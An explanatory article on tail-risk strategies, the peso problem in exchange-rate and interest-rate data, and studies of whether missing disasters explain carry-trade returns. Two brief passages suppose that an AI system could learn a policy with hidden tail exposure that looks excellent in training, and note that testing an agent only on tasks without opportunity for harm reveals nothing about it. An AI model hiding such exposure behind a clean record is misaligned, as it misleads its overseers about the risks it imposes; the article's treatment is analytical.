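# Tail-risk strategies that look good until a rare catastrophe

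## Steady gains and rare disasters: the basic pattern

A tail-risk strategy produces a small gain nearly every time and, on rare occasions, a loss far larger than any of those gains. Traders who sell insurance against market crashes use such strategies, as do drivers who overtake on blind bends. An AI system can learn one if the rare loss seldom or never occurs during training. The strategy's results look excellent until the loss occurs, which may be long after anyone has stopped evaluating it.

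Suppose a policy gains 1 unit with probability 0.99 in each period and loses 150 units with probability 0.01, and suppose the periods are independent of one another. Its expected value per period is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

so whoever bears the results loses about half a unit per period on average. The chance of getting through *n* periods without the big loss is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, which comes to 60.5% for 50 periods and 36.6% for 100. In a run like that every single result equals 1. The sample average is therefore 1 and the sample variance is zero, while the true standard deviation is about 15. Someone who had only the results to go on would conclude that the policy pays 1 per period without any risk.

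| Periods | Chance of no big loss | Total if no big loss occurs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | +10 | −5.1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | +50 | −25.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | +100 | −51 |
| 200 | 13.4% | +200 | −102 |
| 300 | 4.9% | +300 | −153 |

### Terms

A *policy* (or strategy) is a rule for choosing actions, whether a trader, a firm or an AI system follows it. The *disaster* is the rare event that causes a loss far larger than any of the policy's ordinary gains or losses. In the example, it is the loss of 150. A *clean record* is a run of observed results in which the disaster has not occurred.

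*Tail risk* is the risk that comes from rare, extreme outcomes at the bad end of a probability distribution, where the curve thins into a "tail". The economist Raghuram Rajan, then director of research at the International Monetary Fund, included the reward in his definition. In *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Rajan (2005) said that tail risks have a small probability of severe consequences and pay generously the rest of the time. People take them because of the generous pay. A policy has a *hidden tail exposure* when it carries tail risk that does not show in its results so far.

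*Outcome-based evaluation* means judging or rewarding a policy only by its results, while *ex ante assessment* means judging it by the risks it takes, before the results are known. In the example, an evaluator who knows the two probabilities and the two payoffs calculates an expected payoff of −0.51, whatever has happened so far. An evaluator who looks only at a record with no disasters sees an average payoff of +1.

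Outcome-based evaluation can also make a good position look bad. The person on the other side of the example pays 1 in most periods and collects 150 when the disaster comes. That position gains an average of 0.51 per period, but it has a 60.5% chance of losing money in every one of the first 50 periods. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a trader who wrote *Fooled by Randomness*, looked for positions of this sort. The economist John Kay remarked of them in *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers* (2003) that no financial institution will put up with people who lose money nine days out of ten.

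Ex ante assessment requires someone to estimate the chance of disaster, which is 0.01 in the example. The example policy breaks even when that chance is 1 in 151, or about 0.66%. An evaluator who put it at 0.5% would value the policy at about +0.25 per period and approve it. An error of half a percentage point is enough to make a bad policy look good, and errors in practice can be much larger. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that small calibration errors in a model can move a probability from one in a million to one in 50. They conclude that nobody can measure such probabilities reliably, and they would rather make the people who take the risk share the harm. The arithmetic doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because a rough estimate of the tail may still be enough to reject a policy with a clean record, especially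 where the possible loss is very large compared with the gains.

### Pennies in front of a steamroller

Traders compare the pattern to picking up pennies (or nickels, or dimes) in front of a steamroller. The coins stand for the small regular gains and the steamroller for the disaster. People often credit the saying to Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan*, but it is much older. The earliest printed use in Popik's history of the phrase, *Picking up nickels in front of a steamroller*, is from the *Wall Street Journal* of 8 February 1988. A trader at Chicago Research and Trading, an options firm, said its business was "like picking up dimes in front of a bulldozer". Five years later, when the firm was about to be sold to NationsBank, its president Joseph Ritchie recalled the line and added that the dimes had since turned into nickels and pennies. Popik found pennies paired with a steamroller by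 1998, dimes by 1999 and nickels by 2002. An early penny version, in the annual report of the company Leucadia, is about car insurance, which the company expected to become dangerous and not very rewarding.

The trader of 1988 added that you can make a lot of money this way but have to keep your eye on the bulldozer. That advice assumes you can see the danger. The trader may be able to, but an investor or manager who receives only a monthly report of the gains cannot.

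Kay used a more formal name, the "Taleb distribution", for activities that mix many small gains with occasional large losses. His main example was bad driving in France. Overtaking on the inside saves a little time on almost every trip, and most of the young men who do it arrive safely. Smoking was another example, since most smokers do not get lung cancer. Kay thought people keep up such habits because they can easily separate the losses from the gains. They see a crash as an unforeseeable event with its own causes, much as accountants book an unusual loss as an "exceptional item" instead of setting it against ordinary profits.

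After the financial crisis, Kay returned to the subject in *Tailgaters blight markets and motorways*, using the example of drivers who follow too close to the car in front. Kay wrote that these drivers regard the case against tailgating as pure theory, refuted by their own experience. Most of them will never have an accident, and some of those who do are killed or too badly hurt to warn others. In the numerical example, about 60 of every 100 people who followed the policy for 50 periods could truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong.

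### Options and the Sharpe ratio

Selling options is the plainest financial example of the pattern. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price (the strike price) up to a set date. A *put option* is the right to sell, so it pays off when the market price falls below the strike price. The buyer pays the seller, or "writer", a premium at the start. The seller keeps the premium whatever happens, but has to buy at the strike price if the buyer chooses to sell.

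*An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes an example in which a share trades at $72 and a put with a strike price of $70 costs $2.20 per share, or $220 for a standard 100-share contract. If the share is at $75 when the option expires, the put is worthless and the seller keeps the $220 premium. If the share instead falls to $60 within two weeks, the put is worth $1,020, and a seller who buys it back then has a net loss of $800. If the company failed and the share fell to zero, the seller would pay $7,000 for worthless shares and have a net loss of $6,780, about 31 times the premium.

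A strike price of $70 is close to the market price of $72, so this put would pay out fairly often. A put with a strike price far below the market, which traders call "far out of the money", fits the steamroller saying better. Its premium is small, and it pays nothing unless the price collapses. Kay treats writing such options as the academic description of the behaviour in the saying.

Investors often compare strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average, so a high ratio is supposed to mean a good reward for the risk taken. Sharpe designed the ratio as a forecast, calculated from expected returns. *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* (Kidd, 2011) explains that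 users later began calculating it from past returns instead.

The two versions give very different results for the example policy. With a safe interest rate of zero, the forward-looking ratio is −0.51 divided by 15, or about −0.03. The backward-looking ratio on a clean record is 1 divided by zero, which has no finite value. Real gains vary a little from period to period, so real records avoid this division by zero. If the ordinary gains had a standard deviation of 0.5, a clean record would score 2 per period, and the disaster would have no effect on the score. Kidd warns that the ratio suits returns that follow the symmetrical bell curve of the normal distribution, not strategies with lopsided returns.

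### Why a disaster goes unseen

A dangerous policy can have a clean record because the sample happened not to include a disaster, because the test conditions could not produce one, or because someone concealed the exposure. The results may look identical in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

In the numerical example, the disaster could have struck in any of the 50 periods and by chance did not. Longer observation helps, but slowly. It takes 69 periods before a disaster is more likely than not to have occurred, and 299 before the probability reaches 95%. If the periods are months, those are nearly six years and nearly 25 years. Taleb and Sandis make the general point that averages settle down very slowly when rare events dominate the total, perhaps too slowly to be useful within the working life of the people involved. When an expected disaster is missing from the data in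 this way, economists call it a *peso problem*, after an episode with the Mexican currency.

If the loss of 150 can happen only while interest rates are rising, and rates were steady throughout the period of observation, there was no chance of seeing a disaster. Another thousand periods of steady rates would add nothing. Rajan raised this worry about the financial system in August 2005. The system had come through the stock market crash of 1987, the panic of 1998 and the collapse of internet shares in 2000 and 2001. Rajan asked whether those shocks had been large enough, and in the right places, to be a full test, since a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit. "The absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk," he said. The crisis that began two years later started in credit. A developer has much the same problem when testing an AI agent only on tasks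 that offer no opportunity for the harmful action, because adding more such tasks would not reveal whether the agent would take it.

Concealing a tail risk requires someone who gains from a clean record. Rajan gave the example of a fund manager who writes guarantees against a borrower's default. The manager collects premiums while the portfolio's value fluctuates no more than before, and so seems to be beating the competition without taking extra risk. When the borrower defaults, investors learn of the risk too late. In the longer version of the argument, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) identifies tail risks as the easiest kind to conceal from investors who receive periodic reports. A tail risk adds its premium to report after report without the fluctuations in returns that an ordinary risk causes.

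Taleb and Sandis compare such a manager to a builder who cuts corners in the foundations, where neither the client nor the inspector can easily see. They argue that an agent who shares in the gains but not the losses, and whose employer looks only at past performance, does best by pushing risk into the tail. To do this, the agent does not need to judge probabilities well, only to know which disasters would fall on somebody else. They also allow for involuntary hiding, where the clean record misleads the agent as much as everyone else. Deliberate and involuntary hiding are hard to tell apart from outside, but inspecting the positions would uncover the exposure in either case.

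### Bearing tail risk openly

Bearing tail risk is not wrong in itself. Somebody has to bear the risk that houses burn down, and homeowners are better off when they can pay an insurer to take it. Rajan said in the same speech that wider sharing of risk had made society better off.

In the example, a seller who must pay 150 with probability 0.01 each period breaks even by collecting about 1.52 in each of the other periods, which is the fair price. At a price of 2, the expected profit is 0.48 per period. The seller's record looks riskless until the disaster comes, so an evaluator cannot tell from the record alone whether the price was adequate. The evaluator has to compare the price with the size and probability of the loss.

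An ordinary insurer also has many customers. With 10,000 independent contracts priced at 2 each, about 100 disasters occur in every period. The expected profit is 4,800, with a standard deviation of about 1,500, so an overall loss is unusual. Because claims arrive regularly, the insurer's accounts show what the risk costs. Hidden tail exposure returns when the contracts are not independent and one event can trigger most of them at once.

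That happened at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where groups of investors called syndicates underwrite risks. In the business known as the LMX spiral, syndicates insured other syndicates against exceptionally large losses. *The same old folly starts a new spiral of risk* (Kay, 2007) suggests that people at Lloyd's who understood a little passed risks on to people who understood less, which can concentrate risk instead of spreading it. Financial economics used to teach that this kind of trade spreads risk widely and leaves it with those best able to bear it. Kay recalled the underwriters pointing out that they had collected premiums for many years and paid nothing out. A seller of the example policy would have a 60.5% chance of the same record after 50 periods.

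## The peso problem: drawing conclusions from samples without the rare event

From 1954 until August 1976, the Mexican government held the exchange rate at 12.50 pesos to the US dollar. Peso bank deposits nevertheless paid much more interest than dollar deposits. To anyone who looked only at the exchange rate's record, this looked like free money, since an investor could change dollars into pesos, collect the higher interest, and change back at 12.50. The same gap appeared in the forward market, where traders agree today on the price of a later exchange. The peso traded at a *forward discount*, meaning that a dollar for later delivery cost more than 12.50 pesos. Month after month the exchange rate did not move, and the traders seemed to be repeating the same mistake.

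Capital had been leaving Mexico under President Luis Echeverría. On 31 August 1976 the government gave up the fixed rate, and the peso fell by 46%. The discount now looked like a sensible allowance for a devaluation that had taken a long time to come. According to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the US Treasury lent Mexico $300 million in 1976 and 1977 to steady the currency, and the International Monetary Fund offered $963 million in credits from November 1976.

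Kenneth Rogoff, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw what this meant for statistical tests. His doctoral dissertation, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980), dealt with foreign exchange futures, which are forward contracts traded on an exchange. Obstfeld wrote in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (1987) that, as far as he knew, Rogoff was the first to notice the effect, in the behaviour of peso futures before the devaluation. Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson had already analysed a similar problem in theory, for gold prices under the threat of government intervention in the market.

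The term "peso problem" was in print by April 1980, in the title of a journal article by William Krasker. Many accounts credit it to Milton Friedman, who reportedly explained the Mexican interest gap as fear of a devaluation. That may be right, but the term's precise origin is unknown. Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, traces the idea to Rogoff and also points to Krasker, but does not mention Friedman.

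### Why correct forecasts look wrong

Let S0 be the fixed exchange rate in pesos per dollar, S1 the rate after a devaluation, and *q* the probability that the devaluation comes within the next month. Traders who know these numbers, and who want no extra reward for bearing risk, will set the one-month forward rate at the expected value:

F = (1 − q)S0 + qS1 = S0 + q(S1 − S0)

If no devaluation comes, the rate a month later is still S0, and the forward rate was too high by q(S1 − S0). The error has the same sign in every such month. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month of a devaluation from 12.5 to 20 pesos. The forward rate is then 12.875.

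| Outcome | Probability | Rate a month later | Error (actual minus forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devaluation | 95% | 12.50 | −0.375 |
| Devaluation | 5% | 20.00 | +7.125 |
| Expected value | | 12.875 | 0 |

The traders are exactly right on average, but in 19 months out of 20 they overestimate the price of a dollar by 3%. Anyone who sells them dollars forward gains that 3% in each month without a devaluation and loses 19 times as much when one happens. The forward price is fair, since these gains and losses cancel out on average, but the returns follow the pattern described in the previous section.

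Suppose an economist has 24 months of data with no devaluation in them. Economists call a forward market efficient when its forecast errors average zero and nobody could have predicted them from information available at the time. Here the average error is −0.375, and the errors do not vary, so the standard error (the usual measure of how far a sample average may stray from the true one) is zero. Real exchange rates fluctuate a little even under a peg. If those fluctuations had a standard deviation of 0.1 pesos, the standard error would be about 0.02 and the average error would lie more than 18 standard errors from zero, which most economists would call overwhelming evidence against the traders.

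The correct calculation includes the possibility of a devaluation, even though none occurred. The true standard deviation of the monthly error is about 1.64 pesos, which gives a standard error of 0.33 over 24 months. The observed average is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable. At 5% a month, the chance of 24 months without a devaluation is 29%. An economist who uses the ordinary test would therefore conclude, with great confidence, that a rational market is irrational at least 29% of the time. The economist cannot detect the mistake from the sample, because it lacks the devaluation that would both widen the standard error and correct the average.

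The errors also look serially correlated, meaning that one month's error helps to predict the next. This is obvious when every error is −0.375, but it also holds when *q* drifts. In a nervous period with *q* at 8%, the error is 4.8% of the exchange rate each month, and in a calm one with *q* at 2% it is 1.2%. An economist could therefore predict the size of each error from the forward rate, which should not be possible in an efficient market. Over the full distribution, which includes devaluations, the forward rate would not help to predict the error.

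Krasker (1980), in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, concluded that the standard tests of market efficiency are not always valid when there is a small probability of a large change in the exchange rate. The paper's example was the forward market between the German mark and the British pound during Germany's hyperinflation of the early 1920s, where the rare event was presumably a sudden end to the inflation. Earlier researchers had found this market inefficient, but Krasker developed an alternative test for such cases and reversed their conclusion.

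A peso problem can bias a forecast so badly that it points in the wrong direction. Obstfeld showed this with a model in which people fear a single permanent jump in a country's money supply. The jump has a fixed probability each period, and the longer it fails to come, the smaller people expect it to be. While they are afraid, the currency is weak and the country's interest rates are high, as they should be if a fall is likely. As the fear fades, the currency recovers. In a sample without the jump, high interest rates therefore come before a rise in the currency instead of the fall that people feared.

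Real currencies behaved like this after exchange rates began to float in 1973. Obstfeld compared monthly movements of the dollar with the gap between dollar and foreign interest rates from 1975 to 1985. If the interest gap were an unbiased forecast, a one-point gap in favour of the dollar would go with a one-point fall in the dollar. The estimated fall was −2.19 points against the yen, −1.78 against the mark, −1.48 against the pound and −0.48 against the French franc, so the dollar tended to rise instead. By the usual standard errors, only the yen and pound figures are clearly different from 1, but a peso problem makes those standard errors unreliable. Obstfeld's model shows that rational traders could have produced such numbers, but it doesn't show that they did. Obstfeld also discussed two rival explanations, speculative bubbles and a reward for bearing risk.

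### Events that come less often than expected

A sample can be biased even if it contains the rare event. Suppose the event can recur, people correctly expect it in a fraction *q* of months, and it occurs in a fraction *f* of the sample. The average forecast error is then (f − q)(S1 − S0), which gives the Mexican case when *f* is zero. If *q* is 5% and the event happens twice in 100 months instead of the expected five times, the bias is 60% as large as if it had never happened. The chance of two or fewer occurrences is about 12%, so such a sample would not be unusual. If the event happens more often than expected, the bias changes sign.

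Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001) take this broader definition from a survey by the economist Martin Evans. In *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, they write that a peso problem arises when events occur in the sample much more or less often than their prior probabilities imply, and the difference distorts the statistics. Evans's survey, *Peso Problems*, extends the idea from exchange rates to asset prices in general, including the relation between the returns people expect and those they get.

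Economists usually apply the broader idea with a *regime-switching model*. In this model, the economy moves at random among a few states, or regimes, each with its own average and volatility, and people know the chances of moving from one to another. Lewis's study of US interest rates is an early application. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped steering interest rates and began controlling a measure of bank reserves instead. The average one-month interest rate on dollar deposits held outside the United States rose from 7.6% in the mid-1970s to 15.3%. Press reports suggested that many people thought political pressure would force the Fed to go back to steering interest rates, which it did in late 1982.

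Anyone who expected a return to lower rates would accept a three-month deposit paying less than the current one-month rate. But as long as the Fed kept its policy, rolling over one-month deposits paid better, so buyers of three-month deposits seemed to be making a systematic error. Lewis used the peso formula again, writing the expected future interest rate as a weighted average of the forecasts under the two policies. Lewis could estimate the weight because the data included the other policy, before 1979 and after 1982, and used foreign interest rates to make the forecasts for each period.

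The first estimates were impossible as probabilities, at −1.4 to −2.6 for a switch within one month and 1.4 to 2.0 for a switch within two. Lewis then assumed that the Fed would not switch back within those two months, which links the two probabilities. The estimates became 26% to 29% for one month and 45% to 50% for two. When Lewis let the probability vary, it ranged from about 4% in the spring of 1980 to 48% in the summer of 1981, when short-term rates were at record highs and political pressure was strongest.

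That timing is encouraging, but the size of the estimates is a problem. If the chance of a switch was 26% every month, the new policy had an expected life of about four months and roughly one chance in 30,000 of lasting nearly three years. Such bad luck is hard to believe. Letting the probability vary helps only if it was low for most of the period. Lewis also reports that a statistical test did not reject the model's restrictions, but this is weak support because the same test did not reject the first version, which produced negative probabilities.

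Bekaert and colleagues studied a larger puzzle about the *term structure*, the relation between interest rates on short and long loans. According to the expectations hypothesis, a long-term rate is the average of the short-term rates people expect, plus a constant. So long rates should rise when they are unusually far above short rates. A regression scaled to test this should give a slope of 1. With monthly data from 1972 to 1996, Bekaert and colleagues got slopes of −2.0, −3.1 and −4.2 for US bonds of one, three and five years. The British slopes were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

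Their explanation starts from the early 1980s, when the five-year US rate reached 15.9%. Under the expectations hypothesis, investors expected short rates to average about that much over the next five years. Given how widely short rates normally vary, a rate of 23% would not have been unusual. But US short rates never went above 16.3% in the sample, and that peak came six months before the peak in long rates. Three-month rates above 19% did occur in Italy, Japan and Australia, so American investors may have been insuring themselves against a rise that happened in other countries but not in the US.

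To test this, Bekaert and colleagues fitted one model with three regimes to interest rates from seven countries, treating each country's history as a separate draw from the same process. In the model, the regime with the highest and most volatile rates prevails 14.9% of the time. The United States spent 11% of its months in that regime, almost all of them in the period Lewis had studied, while Britain spent 17% and Australia 37%. Bekaert and colleagues then generated 200,000 artificial histories, each about as long as the real one, in which the expectations hypothesis was true by construction, and ran the regressions on each.

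Slopes far below 1 were much more common in the artificial histories than textbook statistics imply. The US slope for one-year bonds was unusual but could have arisen by bad luck. The five-year slope of −4.2 was too low to attribute to bad luck, since 99.5% of the artificial histories gave a slope above −0.45. The histories that came closest to the US slopes also had far too few high-rate months. For five-year bonds, the high-rate regime filled only 2% of those histories, compared with about 11% of the actual US data. The high-rate regime was rarer in the US data than expected, but not nearly rare enough to explain the anomaly.

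Bekaert and colleagues improved the model by adding a small reward for holding longer bonds, with the reward rising and falling with interest rates. This strengthened the effect of the missing months, and the model then passed their tests for one-year and three-year bonds but still failed for five-year bonds. These results all assume that seven countries share one distribution. The researchers call this a reasonable starting point because the countries are industrial democracies with similar goals and similar shocks. The results are less convincing for a reader who thinks the United States could never have gone through what Australia did in the 1980s.

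### When people are slow to believe in a change

Forecasts can also err repeatedly in the same direction after the rare event has happened, if people take time to recognise it. Lewis developed this variant in a 1989 article on changing beliefs and systematic forecast errors. Suppose a government with a history of inflation really has reformed. A calm month has a probability of 90% under the new policy and 60% under the old one, and people initially put the chance that the reform is real at 10%. Under Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, five calm months in a row raise that figure to 46%, and ten raise it to 86%. During those months people reasonably keep allowing for a return of inflation, so their inflation forecasts tend to be too high.

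Errors from learning shrink as evidence builds up, even without a second event, while errors from an expected devaluation last as long as the danger does. The two are easy to confuse in practice because people may be unsure both whether a policy has changed and whether it will change back. In an example from Obstfeld, a US Treasury Secretary announces that the dollar is too strong. Traders expect the Fed to act and repeatedly underestimate the dollar, revising their expectations only when no action follows.

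### An excuse for any failed model

The peso problem is too easy to use as an explanation, because any theory that predicts the wrong returns can be rescued by saying that investors feared something that did not happen. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) describes how prices that allow for extreme possibilities make markets look flawed even if they are not, but a market that really was flawed would look the same. Obstfeld, crediting Robert Flood and Peter Garber, makes a similar point about speculative bubbles. Prices on a bubble path are indistinguishable from prices that reflect a policy change people have good reason to expect.

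In the formula, the data determine only the product q(S1 − S0). A monthly error of 3% fits a 5% chance that the dollar will rise by 60% against the peso, but it fits a 10% chance of a 30% rise or a 1% chance of a 300% rise equally well. Because the probability and the size of the rise are both free, the hypothesis can match any average error. Bekaert and colleagues, again following Evans, put the objection most bluntly when they ask how anyone can estimate the distribution if a peso problem exists only when there are too few data to do so.

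They took the missing numbers from other countries, and Lewis took them from other years. Once outside evidence has fixed how bad the event is and how often it happens, the hypothesis can fail, and it did for the five-year US bonds. The length of the quiet period is a further check, as with the 26% a month in Lewis's estimates. A high *q* explains large errors but makes a long wait improbable, so a researcher who invokes a missing event has to find a value consistent with both the errors and the wait. For example, 5% a month could describe the last year or two of the Mexican peg but not its whole life, because the chance of getting through 20 years at that rate is less than one in 200,000.

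Obstfeld required a data set covering many similar episodes, including some in which the feared event occurred. Suppose forward rates imply a 5% monthly chance of devaluation for each of many pegged currencies, and researchers collect 480 currency-months of data. If traders are right, there should be about 24 devaluations. Finding only five would be strong evidence that traders exaggerate the danger, provided the pegs do not tend to break at the same time. If one crisis would break most of them, 480 currency-months may contain little more information than a few years of data on a single currency.

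Researchers can also ask people what they expect. Frankel and Froot, in *Interpreting Tests of Forward Discount Bias Using Survey Data*, used surveys of exchange-rate forecasts to divide the forward discount into the depreciation people expected and a reward for bearing risk. They attributed the bias in the discount overwhelmingly to systematic errors in expectations. This is evidence against the reward for risk as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether people forecast badly or sensibly allowed for an event that did not happen. A survey could distinguish the two only if it asked respondents for the probability of a large move as well as a single best forecast. Option prices contain some of that information, since puts far out of the money cost more when traders think a large fall is likely.

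## Whether missing disasters explain high returns on currencies, shares and options

Some investments have paid far more over the decades than their ordinary ups and downs seem to justify. Economists have three rival explanations. A rare disaster may be missing from the data, so that the true average return is lower than the measured one. The true average may be high because investors want a higher return for bearing disaster risk. Or the market may misprice the investment.

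The insurance seller from the first section, who charges 2 per period against a 1% chance of losing 150, shows how a return can be split between the explanations. In a sample without a disaster, the seller gains 2 per period. Of that, 1.52 appears only because the disaster is missing, and it would vanish in a long enough sample. The other 0.48 is true average profit. It is compensation for risk if the buyers know the odds and still want the cover, or the result of mispricing if they overestimate the danger.

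| Explanation | Average gain in a long sample with disasters | Average gain after buying insurance, in a sample without disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing disaster | About zero | About zero |
| Pay for disaster risk | Positive | About zero |
| Mispricing | Positive | Positive, unless insurers make the same mistake |

Buying insurance therefore tests whether a gain is related to disasters, but it can't show whether the gain is compensation for disaster risk or the result of a sample that happens to lack disasters. Telling these apart takes a long sample or outside evidence on how often disasters happen. A gain that remains after buying insurance may be compensation for a more ordinary risk, so it doesn't prove mispricing.

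### The carry trade

In a *carry trade*, an investor borrows a currency with a low interest rate and lends one with a high rate. *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2008) gives an example from 8 November 2007, when the three-month interest rate was 0.87% a year in yen and 7.09% in Australian dollars. Over a year at those rates, the trade would gain about 6.2% if the exchange rate didn't change, and would lose money if the Australian dollar fell by more than 5.8% against the yen. The paper found that a wide interest gap goes with a higher risk of a currency crash. It links the crashes to carry traders selling at the same time when they run short of funding or become less willing to take risks.

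*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) measures the trade's returns for 20 currencies against the US dollar from 1976 to mid-2009. Spread equally across the currencies, the trade gained 4.8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for US shares. Its worst month was a loss of 8.9%, in March 1991. In the financial crisis it lost 10.7% from peak to trough, while US shares lost 51.6%. The usual measures of risk explain almost none of the gain. The Fama-French model, a standard way of predicting returns from exposure to the share market, predicts a gain of 0.19% a year.

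To find out how much of the gain was connected with a crash, Burnside and colleagues limited the losses with options. An investor who has agreed to buy a currency can cap the loss with a put option, and one who has agreed to sell can cap it with a *call option*, the right to buy. They used options on six currencies from February 1987 to April 2009, with strike prices close to the market price ("at the money"). The average gain fell from 2.96% a year without options to 1.58% with them, or to 1.21% after the cost of trading the options.

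About half of the gain survived, which looks like evidence against a peso problem. Burnside and colleagues concluded that a peso problem explains the gain anyway. Their argument starts from the fact that the insured trade still loses a little in a crash, on average 1.05% of the amount bet in that month. A dollar lost in the disaster hurts the same whichever trade loses it. So if the disaster explains both gains, the losses must be in the same proportion as the gains:

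uninsured loss ≈ 1.05% × (0.25% ÷ 0.13%) ≈ 2.0%

where 0.25% and 0.13% are the average monthly gains without and with insurance. After an adjustment for ordinary risk, their estimate is 2.2%. That is hardly a disaster, and the 20-currency version of the trade lost about 4% in both August and September 2008.

Such a small loss can justify the gains only if it comes when investors value an extra dollar far more than usual. Burnside and colleagues assumed a 1.7% chance of disaster each year, based on a study by Emi Nakamura and others of consumption in 24 countries. A dollar would then have to be worth 93 times as much to investors in a disaster as in normal times. The ratio was still 12 when they assumed a 1.1% chance each month, which would give their sample only a 5% chance of containing no disaster.

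The method is circular, because some ratio will always fit the gains. Burnside and colleagues admit this, and as a check they repeated the calculation for US shares, with and without puts, and got a ratio of 68. They call its similarity to the earlier figure of 93 remarkable, but that figure has a standard error of about 48, so the two could have been much further apart and still counted as agreeing.

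### How much of the gain is due to crash risk

Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, used a similar method and concluded that peso problems do not explain the returns. The study covered ten major currencies from 1999 to mid-2012 and used options far out of the money, which cost less than at-the-money options and take away less of the gain because they do not cover moderate falls. Jurek also insured each currency pair directly, whereas Burnside and colleagues insured every currency against the US dollar. Jurek argues that insuring against the US dollar is wasteful for a trade between, say, the Australian dollar and the yen, because the investor pays twice for protection against US dollar swings that cancel out.

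The insured trade earned about 5.3% a year, only 0.2 to 0.3 points less than the uninsured one. Option prices would have had to imply about 40% more volatility to wipe out the gain. But the insurance was unusual because Jurek set the strike prices further from the market when volatility was high, so a "crash" always meant a fall that was large relative to volatility at the time. In autumn 2008 the insured and uninsured trades both lost nearly 35% from peak to trough, over a run of bad months. An investor who considers a 35% loss a disaster would conclude that the sample included one and that the insurance did not cover it.

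The answer has also changed with the data. In an earlier draft, Jurek found that the insured trade had returns indistinguishable from zero when it had no net exposure to the dollar.

Two other studies attribute a larger share to crash risk. *Crash Risk in Currency Markets* (Farhi, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015) estimated the share by fitting a model of world disasters to currency option prices. *Carry Trade and Currency Crash Risk* (Kütük and van Wijnbergen, 2025) compared insured and uninsured lending in Turkish lira.

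| Study | Currencies and period | Method | Share of gain due to crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside and colleagues | Six against the dollar, 1987–2009 | At-the-money options | 47% lost to insurance |
| Jurek | Ten major currencies, 1999–2012 | Options far out of the money | Under 10%; 20–30% after trading costs |
| Farhi and colleagues | Advanced countries, 1996–2014 | Model fitted to option prices | More than a third |
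| Kütük and van Wijnbergen | Turkish lira, 2006–2019 | At-the-money options | 46–77% |

The Turkish range is not very reliable. The uninsured one-month trade gained an average of 1.78% a year and the insured one 0.67%, but the uninsured returns had a standard deviation of 53%. With 14 years of monthly returns, that gives the average a standard error of about 4 points. The true average gain could be zero, so expressing the effect of insurance as a percentage of it doesn't mean much.

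Kütük and van Wijnbergen have better evidence. They used the Turkish central bank's survey of exchange-rate forecasts to calculate the returns investors expected, which exclude later surprises. Expected returns rose when option prices implied a greater risk of a crash. If investors were only breaking even on average, their expected return would stay near zero however great the risk, so the result favours the view that high returns compensate investors for risk. As with the surveys in the previous section, though, respondents may have left the crash out of their forecasts.

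### Paid for the risk, or lucky so far

In *Rare Disasters and Exchange Rates*, Farhi and Gabaix (2008) built a model in which the carry trade really is profitable. A disaster can strike the whole world, and some currencies would fall further than others, so lenders demand higher interest on the riskier ones. As in Obstfeld's model, a risky currency recovers as the danger fades, so high interest rates tend to come before a rise in the currency.

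Obstfeld's pattern appeared only in samples without the feared event. Farhi and Gabaix say that their model "does not suffer from a Peso problem", because its pattern also holds in samples with the expected number of disasters. Lenders in the model collect more than their expected loss because the loss would come when everybody is poor and money is worth most.

In the published version of their paper, Farhi and Gabaix (2016) calculate that disasters matter about five times as much to investors as they would if investors didn't mind risk. Roughly speaking, insurance with an expected payout of 1 sells for 5. The seller appears to earn 5 in a sample without disasters but earns 4 on average in the long run, so the missing disaster accounts for only a fifth of the apparent gain. The figure of five comes from data on past economic disasters. It was ten in the 2008 version, which used an earlier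 set of disaster estimates.

The model also predicts high interest rates and average returns for currencies whose puts are expensive compared with calls. Farhi and Gabaix report that the data broadly support this. Li, Sarno and Zinna (2025), in *Skewness Risk Premia and the Cross-Section of Currency Returns*, tested a related idea on up to 28 currencies from 1998 to 2021. They measured the price of insurance against lopsided currency movements by comparing the lopsidedness implied by option prices with what then occurred. Buying the 20% of currencies where this insurance cost most and selling the 20% where it cost least earned an average of 5.35% a year, even after heavy losses in the financial crisis and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Because the sample includes both episodes, it is hard to attribute the gain to missing disasters, unless investors fear something worse than either.

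Corsetti and Marin (2020), in *A Century of Arbitrage and Disaster Risk Pricing in the Foreign Exchange Market*, used a longer record, following the dollar and the pound from 1920 to 2016. Carry trades with three-month bonds mostly made money in normal times and lost it in the 1930s, in the currency crisis of the 1990s and after 2007. In those periods the currency with the higher interest rate fell by more than the interest gap. This is good evidence that the risk is real and that a sample without such periods exaggerates the gain, but weaker evidence on the size of the true average, since it covers one pair of currencies and three crises, and capital controls make the decades after the Second World War unusable.

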